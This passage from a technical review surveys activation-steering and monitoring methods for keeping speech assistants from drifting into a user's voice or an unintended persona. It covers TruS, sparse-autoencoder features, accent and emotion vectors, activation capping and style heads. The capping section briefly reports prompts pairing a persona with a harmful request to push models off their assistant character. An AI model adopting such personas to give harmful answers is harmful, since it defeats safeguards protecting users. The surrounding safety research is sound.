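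The researchers also tested software meant to hide the user's identity from Moshi by changing the user's voice before the speech reaches the model. This raised the equal error rate from 6.4% to 36.9%. If Moshi then imitated its user, it would presumably copy the substitute voice, so the monitor would need only that voice's voiceprint.

The protection is incomplete, and it weakened over ten turns of conversation. It also made Moshi slower and less accurate. Its response delay rose from 0.50 to 0.72 seconds, and a score for how closely its text answers matched reference answers in meaning fell from 0.50 to 0.39. The researchers did not measure whether the altered speech still conveyed the user's emotion, which an assistant may need in order to respond well.

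## Could steering keep a model's voice and persona stable?

Steering might correct a wrong voice or persona while the model is still speaking, whereas a monitor can only detect it. It works by changing the model's internal vectors, without retraining. Most of the relevant experiments used text models or speech synthesisers, which read a given text aloud. An assistant that listens and speaks at the same time is harder to steer, because the vectors that shape its speech also carry information about what it hears.

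### Steering away from one person's voice

Many synthesisers can copy a voice from a short recording. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) describe TruS, which stops a synthesiser from copying the voices of people who have opted out. They tested it on F5-TTS, which starts with noise and refines it into speech over many steps.

The researchers first recorded F5-TTS's vectors while it copied 30 people who had not objected, using one utterance from each. The average of these vectors is the prototype P, with a separate one for each layer and step. When someone asks for a listed person's voice, TruS takes the current vector X, finds the direction s in which it differs from the prototype, and subtracts that part:

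s = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

X′ = X − α(X · s)s

If P is (3, 0) and X is (3, 4), then s is (0, 1). With α = 1, the result is (3, 0), the prototype itself. The researchers used α = 1.2, which gives (3, −0.8), slightly past the prototype.

TruS measures how similar X is to P in each layer and doesn't steer the layers where the two are most alike. In the remaining layers, it steers only at the steps where the similarity is below that layer's average. This selection reduced word errors for some voices, but for people who weren't in the training data, steering every layer worked about as well.

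The table shows results for ten listed people whose recordings were in the synthesiser's training data. The two unlearning methods retrain the synthesiser. The hours are for two graphics processors.

| Method | Training hours | Similarity, listed people | Similarity, other people | Word errors, listed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0.657 | 0.678 | 3.4% |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 48 | 0.106 | 0.290 | 3.7% |
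| Teacher-guided unlearning | 430 | 0.510 | 0.549 | 4.0% |
| TruS | 0 | 0.477 | 0.678 | 3.3% |

The software turns on TruS only for listed people, so other people's voices are unaffected. Sample-guided unlearning hides listed voices far better, but it makes the synthesiser much worse at copying anyone else.

TruS also worked on ten people who were not in the training data, which is important for an assistant that talks to strangers. Speaker similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488, while the word error rate rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. In a separate test with acted emotional speech, TruS barely changed the emotion.

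A similarity of 0.48 may not be low enough to hide a speaker's identity. Lee and colleagues call the 0.510 from teacher-guided unlearning insufficient, and their own score is only slightly lower. They also report no listening test and no yes-or-no decisions about whether two clips share a speaker.

To stop an assistant from imitating its user, engineers could treat the user as the listed person. They would also need a different prototype, most obviously the assistant's own voice, because steering towards an average of 30 other speakers could produce another wrong voice.

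### Changing gender, accent and emotion

Many synthesisers contain a language model that turns text into audio tokens. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the small language model inside CosyVoice3. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each, 50 of which could be active at a time. Gemini labelled the audio features from one-second clips in which they were most active. The labels were only moderately reliable, so the steering tests are better evidence of what the features do.

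The researchers steered three features at layer 20, using 40 voices and 10 texts:

- Strengthening a laughter feature raised the probability of laughter, as judged by a classifier, from 0.02 to 0.79.
- A gender feature moved the probability that a voice was male from 0.63 to 0.94 in one direction and 0.06 in the other. It worked on both male and female voice samples.
- A speaking-rate feature changed the average length of the speech from 4.0 seconds to 10.6 or 2.7.

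Koriagin and colleagues report that the words stayed the same. However, the interventions were 50 to 60 times each feature's usual scale. They show that these features can control the sound, but not that a voice would change this way in ordinary use. According to the paper's appendix, the intervention also changed the vectors for the voice sample, so the synthesiser may have misread the sample's gender instead of overriding it. Gender is only part of a voice, so holding this feature steady wouldn't preserve a particular person's timbre.

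Accent steering has to change how someone pronounces words without changing who they sound like. Yang and Hansen tried this in Qwen3-TTS, using four speakers with a Chinese accent and four with an American one. They computed an accent vector as the difference between the two groups' average vectors. Because this difference would also include differences between the speakers' voices, they randomly altered the pitch, resonances and frequency balance of about 70% of the recordings to reduce the problem. They then subtracted the accent vector while the model generated speech and rescaled each resulting vector to its original length.

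Steering the larger of two models raised the share of clips that a classifier labelled American from 1% to 89%. Word errors fell from 3.4% to 2.2%, but speaker similarity also fell, from 0.84 to 0.76. Altering the recordings helped only a little, as similarity was 0.75 without it. Doubling the steering strength changed the speaker's identity much more.

Some of the drop in similarity may come from the measurement, because speaker embeddings also respond to accent. When Yang and Hansen removed accent directions from the embeddings, the drop shrank by about a quarter. Two speaker networks then matched 99% and 95% of the steered clips to the original speaker, up from 84% and 88%. For the smaller model, one of the networks matched only 88% even then. The correction may overstate similarity, because directions that separate accents also help to separate speakers. Still, 13 listeners rated the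 steered voices' similarity of timbre at more than 4.1 out of 5 on average.

*EmoSteer-TTS* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) steers emotion using recordings from many speakers, balanced by gender, so that individual voices would mostly average out. The method subtracts the average vectors for neutral speech from those for emotional speech, keeps the parts that most affect the emotion, and preserves the length of each vector it steers. In F5-TTS, the output moved clearly towards the target emotion, while speaker similarity fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. Word errors rose from 2.1% to 2.8%, and stronger steering could make the speech unintelligible.

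Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, controlled for the speaker more strictly. They generated the same sentences in the same voices with different emotions, then chose the six features that appeared most reliably with each emotion. Steering with the sadness features still gave a speaker similarity of 0.48, lower than the 0.64 for six random features. For happiness, the chosen features gave a higher similarity than the random ones, 0.52 compared with 0.46.

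One emotion feature raised the average pitch by 23 hertz, which could lower a similarity score even if listeners still recognised the speaker. Automatic measures can also understate what steering does. For anger, the chosen features scored 0.91 for similarity to the target emotion, compared with 0.89 for random ones. But across emotions, 20 listeners rated the chosen features 3.2 out of 5 for emotional accuracy and the random ones 1.8.

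### Holding a persona in place

Activation capping, the method Lu and colleagues used to reduce harmful answers, sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis. If v is the direction of the axis and τ is the minimum, then

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

For example, with v = (1, 0) and τ = 5, the vector (2, 7) becomes (5, 7), while (8, 7) stays the same. Capping therefore changes activations only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant end, whereas ordinary steering shifts them at every step.

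The researchers set τ near the average for ordinary Assistant answers. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that combined a persona with a harmful request, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. For example, a harmful answer rate of 80% would fall to about 32%.

Capping did not reduce the models' overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum using these tests and the harmful prompts, so the benefit may be smaller on new tasks.

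Such benchmarks can also miss damage to the text. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) added persona vectors to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For five of the six personas, general-knowledge scores changed by no more than half a point, even at steering strengths that made the writing incoherent. Instruction-following scores also did not reflect the early stages of this breakdown. Capping is milder than constant steering, but its effect on coherence needs a separate test.

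The same study describes a way to steer with less damage. Each attention layer adds up the outputs of several heads, which collect information from earlier tokens. In each model, three heads in a single layer, which the researchers call style modulation heads, contributed most to all six personas: heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama.

GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed a trait and how coherent they were. With coherence held at 80 or above, steering the three heads in Qwen gave an average humour score of 60.7, compared with 28.9 for steering the combined output of all the heads in that layer. Across tests that strengthened or weakened each persona, steering the heads gave the best trade-off in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

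Switching off high-scoring heads in three of Qwen's layers sharply weakened the persona specified in the prompt. Coherence and general knowledge held up, and switching off random heads had no such effect. But these heads carry intended traits as well as unwanted ones, so removing them from a bank's assistant could make it less patient and formal. To keep a persona stable, engineers would have to steer the heads towards the intended character rather than switch them off.

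Steering a persona may be harder in larger models. Izawa and colleagues found style heads in several layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, so engineers may not be able to control a persona from a single layer.

Steering can also go wrong over long stretches of text. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which a small Llama model continued a sea story from its own output while being steered between calm and storm. A judge model classified 50% of the passages as degenerate without steering and 65% with the simplest form of steering. These rates don't carry over to an assistant, which gets new input from its user, but a persona anchor would still need tests on long conversations.

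### When the probe moves but the behaviour doesn't

Steering can move a model's vectors in the intended direction without usefully changing its behaviour. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, found this in speech recognisers that make more mistakes for some groups of speakers. One recogniser built on HuBERT got 12.0% of words wrong for native Spanish speakers reading an English passage, compared with 3.3% for native English speakers. If the encoder represents accent as a direction, moving the Spanish speakers' vectors towards the native English speakers' average might reduce these errors.

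The researchers tested Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They added a direction for sex, age or accent at one layer, then ran probes on the later layers and counted word errors. The table shows four of the 22 settings they selected from a wider search. The third column gives the share of clips that a probe at the next layer assigned to the target group.

| Model | Intended change | Assigned to target group | Word errors |
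|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Male to female | 5.5% → 99.9% | 12.8% → 12.6% |
| HuBERT | Teens to forties | 17.9% → 98.5% | 27.6% → 27.2% |
| HuBERT | Spanish to English accent | 2.8% → 47.2% | 12.0% → 11.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Male to female | 8.1% → 99.9% | 36.8% → 36.9% |

Word errors clearly fell in only nine of the 22 settings, always by less than 0.7 percentage points. The largest improvement closed about 8% of the gap between Spanish and English speakers, and it came from the setting with the smallest probe shift in the table. In wav2vec 2.0, steering led the probe to classify nearly every man as a woman but did not improve recognition. Errors rose slightly, by an amount small enough to be chance.

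Steering can easily shift a probe's score by a large amount, even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction. If the score is w · h, adding αw/‖w‖ to h raises the score by α‖w‖. Each Transformer layer adds its output to its input, so much of the change can carry over to the next layer's probe. In the toy model with Anna and Ben, steering could likewise change which speaker the probe identified without changing the answer.

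In wav2vec 2.0, the shift had almost disappeared by the last layer, where the probe classified 40% of the men as women without steering and 41% with it. Later layers seem to have undone the change. In Whisper, the shift lasted to the end of the encoder, but word errors still fell by only 0.2 points, so the fading of the shift can't explain all the poor results.

A more general explanation is that recognisers don't rely much on these directions to identify words. Accent also affects particular sounds, but Bourrel and colleagues added the same vector at every moment. Differences in recording quality or speaking rate may also cause some of the errors. The researchers did not systematically test random vectors, so even the small improvements may not have come from changing the speaker information.

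The synthesis experiments were more likely to succeed because they changed a property of the output. A synthesiser needs information about pitch, accent and emotion to produce a voice, while a recogniser only has to produce words and can discard much of what distinguishes speakers.

Koriagin and colleagues chose their steering directions by generating speech with candidate features and scoring the sound, while Izawa and colleagues steered the attention heads they had identified, and switched them off, to confirm their role. Probe accuracy is a much less dependable guide to what to steer. In Whisper, the probe for sex was most accurate at layer 9, but steering worked best at layer 23.

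Steering vectors based on average differences can improve performance on some speech tasks. *SALSA* (2026), which instead trains the vectors directly on correct transcripts, argues too broadly that they suit speech tasks poorly. In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same recordings with different instructions and subtracted the average vectors for other tasks from those for transcription. Adding the result to Qwen2-Audio, along with a written prompt, reduced word errors on clean audiobook speech from 2.9% to 2.5%. A similar vector for emotion recognition raised accuracy from 70% to 74%. These vectors represent which task to perform. The model has to use that information, whereas a recogniser may have no use for the speaker's sex.

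This objection matters most if engineers use the same probe to detect imitation and to correct it. They could steer until the probe no longer detects the user's voice, even though the assistant still sounds like the user. Engineers therefore have to test an intervention on the speech the model produces.

### What a combined intervention would need

A voice anchor could combine the direction used in TruS with the limit used in activation capping. Let a be the average vector when the assistant speaks in its own voice, and u the average when it speaks in the user's. Researchers could estimate u by playing the user's recording through the model stream, as Kuli did with emotional speech in Moshi. The intervention would then limit movement towards the user:

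s = (u − a) / ‖u − a‖

h ← h − s · max(h · s − τ, 0)

With s = (1, 0) and τ = 2, the vector (6, 3) becomes (2, 3), while (1, 3) stays the same. If the two voices are alike, u − a is small and its direction is unreliable, so the software should leave the vectors unchanged. This formula also wouldn't stop the assistant from drifting towards a third voice. Preventing that would require a second correction based on the distance from the assistant's own voice.

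The persona needs a separate anchor. The Assistant Axis is a poor choice for a product with its own character, because capping could pull that character towards a generic assistant. Capping could also miss copied opinions. A better anchor would be the average vector for answers that show the intended character, along with limits on traits such as sycophancy. Researchers would have to measure these directions in the speech model itself, since nobody has shown that directions from text models transfer.

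The hardest requirement is that the assistant must still perceive the user's speech accurately. Removing the user's anger from the assistant's voice is useful only if the assistant can still recognise that anger, and switching off emotion-sensitive neurons makes models worse at recognising emotion. In a model that takes turns, engineers can limit steering to the positions where the assistant is speaking, as Yang and Hansen did in their synthesiser. Moshi combines the user's and assistant's streams into one vector at each step, so the same intervention could remove information about the user.

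Steering the user's audio doesn't always damage it. When Baroudi and colleagues steered Qwen2-Audio without a prompt, the average word error rate on audiobooks was 14.9% when they changed only the text positions and 8.4% when they also changed the audio positions. However, their vector represented the transcription task and was built to cancel out information about the speakers. A vector that removes a user's voice could have a very different effect.

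In Moshi, steering only the smaller network that produces the audio tokens might be safer. The main network's vector at the current step would stay unchanged, but the altered speech would still feed into the next step. Steering only the smaller network might not control emotional delivery, since steering Qwen2.5-Omni's speech module had almost no effect on emotion.

Fixed voice samples and training are simpler than steering. PersonaPlex uses both. Roy and colleagues found that it followed its prompts well, but Kim and colleagues found that its voice still drifted in long conversations. Training on a particular voice may keep it more stable than a sample does, since only voices absent from training drifted noticeably in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat*.

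Training can also target persona and delivery. *CharDuplex* trains a model to stay in character over several turns, and *SteerDuplex* (2026) fine-tunes Moshi on recorded conversations and synthetic examples of speech delivered in a requested way. *SteerDuplex* also introduces a test with 390 spoken prompts that combine a task with a request about how to answer. Moshi met the audio criteria in 21% of cases and PersonaPlex in 16%. These results show that models have limited control over their delivery without further training, but the test doesn't measure whether they can keep a voice stable.

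Steering can react during a conversation and needs no new training run, but it can damage the model's speech. It also requires access to the model's internals, so outside developers couldn't add it to a closed model. For most products, it makes more sense as a backup for a trained voice and persona than as a replacement.

No one appears to have published a test of the combined intervention in a conversational speech model. Researchers have steered separate behaviours in such models. Chang and colleagues' perception vector changes how readily a model listens after an interruption, and Chen and colleagues' initiative vector changes how much it talks. Steering the emotion in Moshi's voice has had limited success.

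A reasonable first experiment would be to run PersonaPlex through ten-minute conversations with no steering, with each anchor alone, and with both anchors. Researchers would compare its voice with its original voice and with the user's, have people judge its persona from transcripts, and test whether it still recognized the user's words and mood. They should also steer with random vectors of the same strength to check whether any improvement comes from the anchors themselves.
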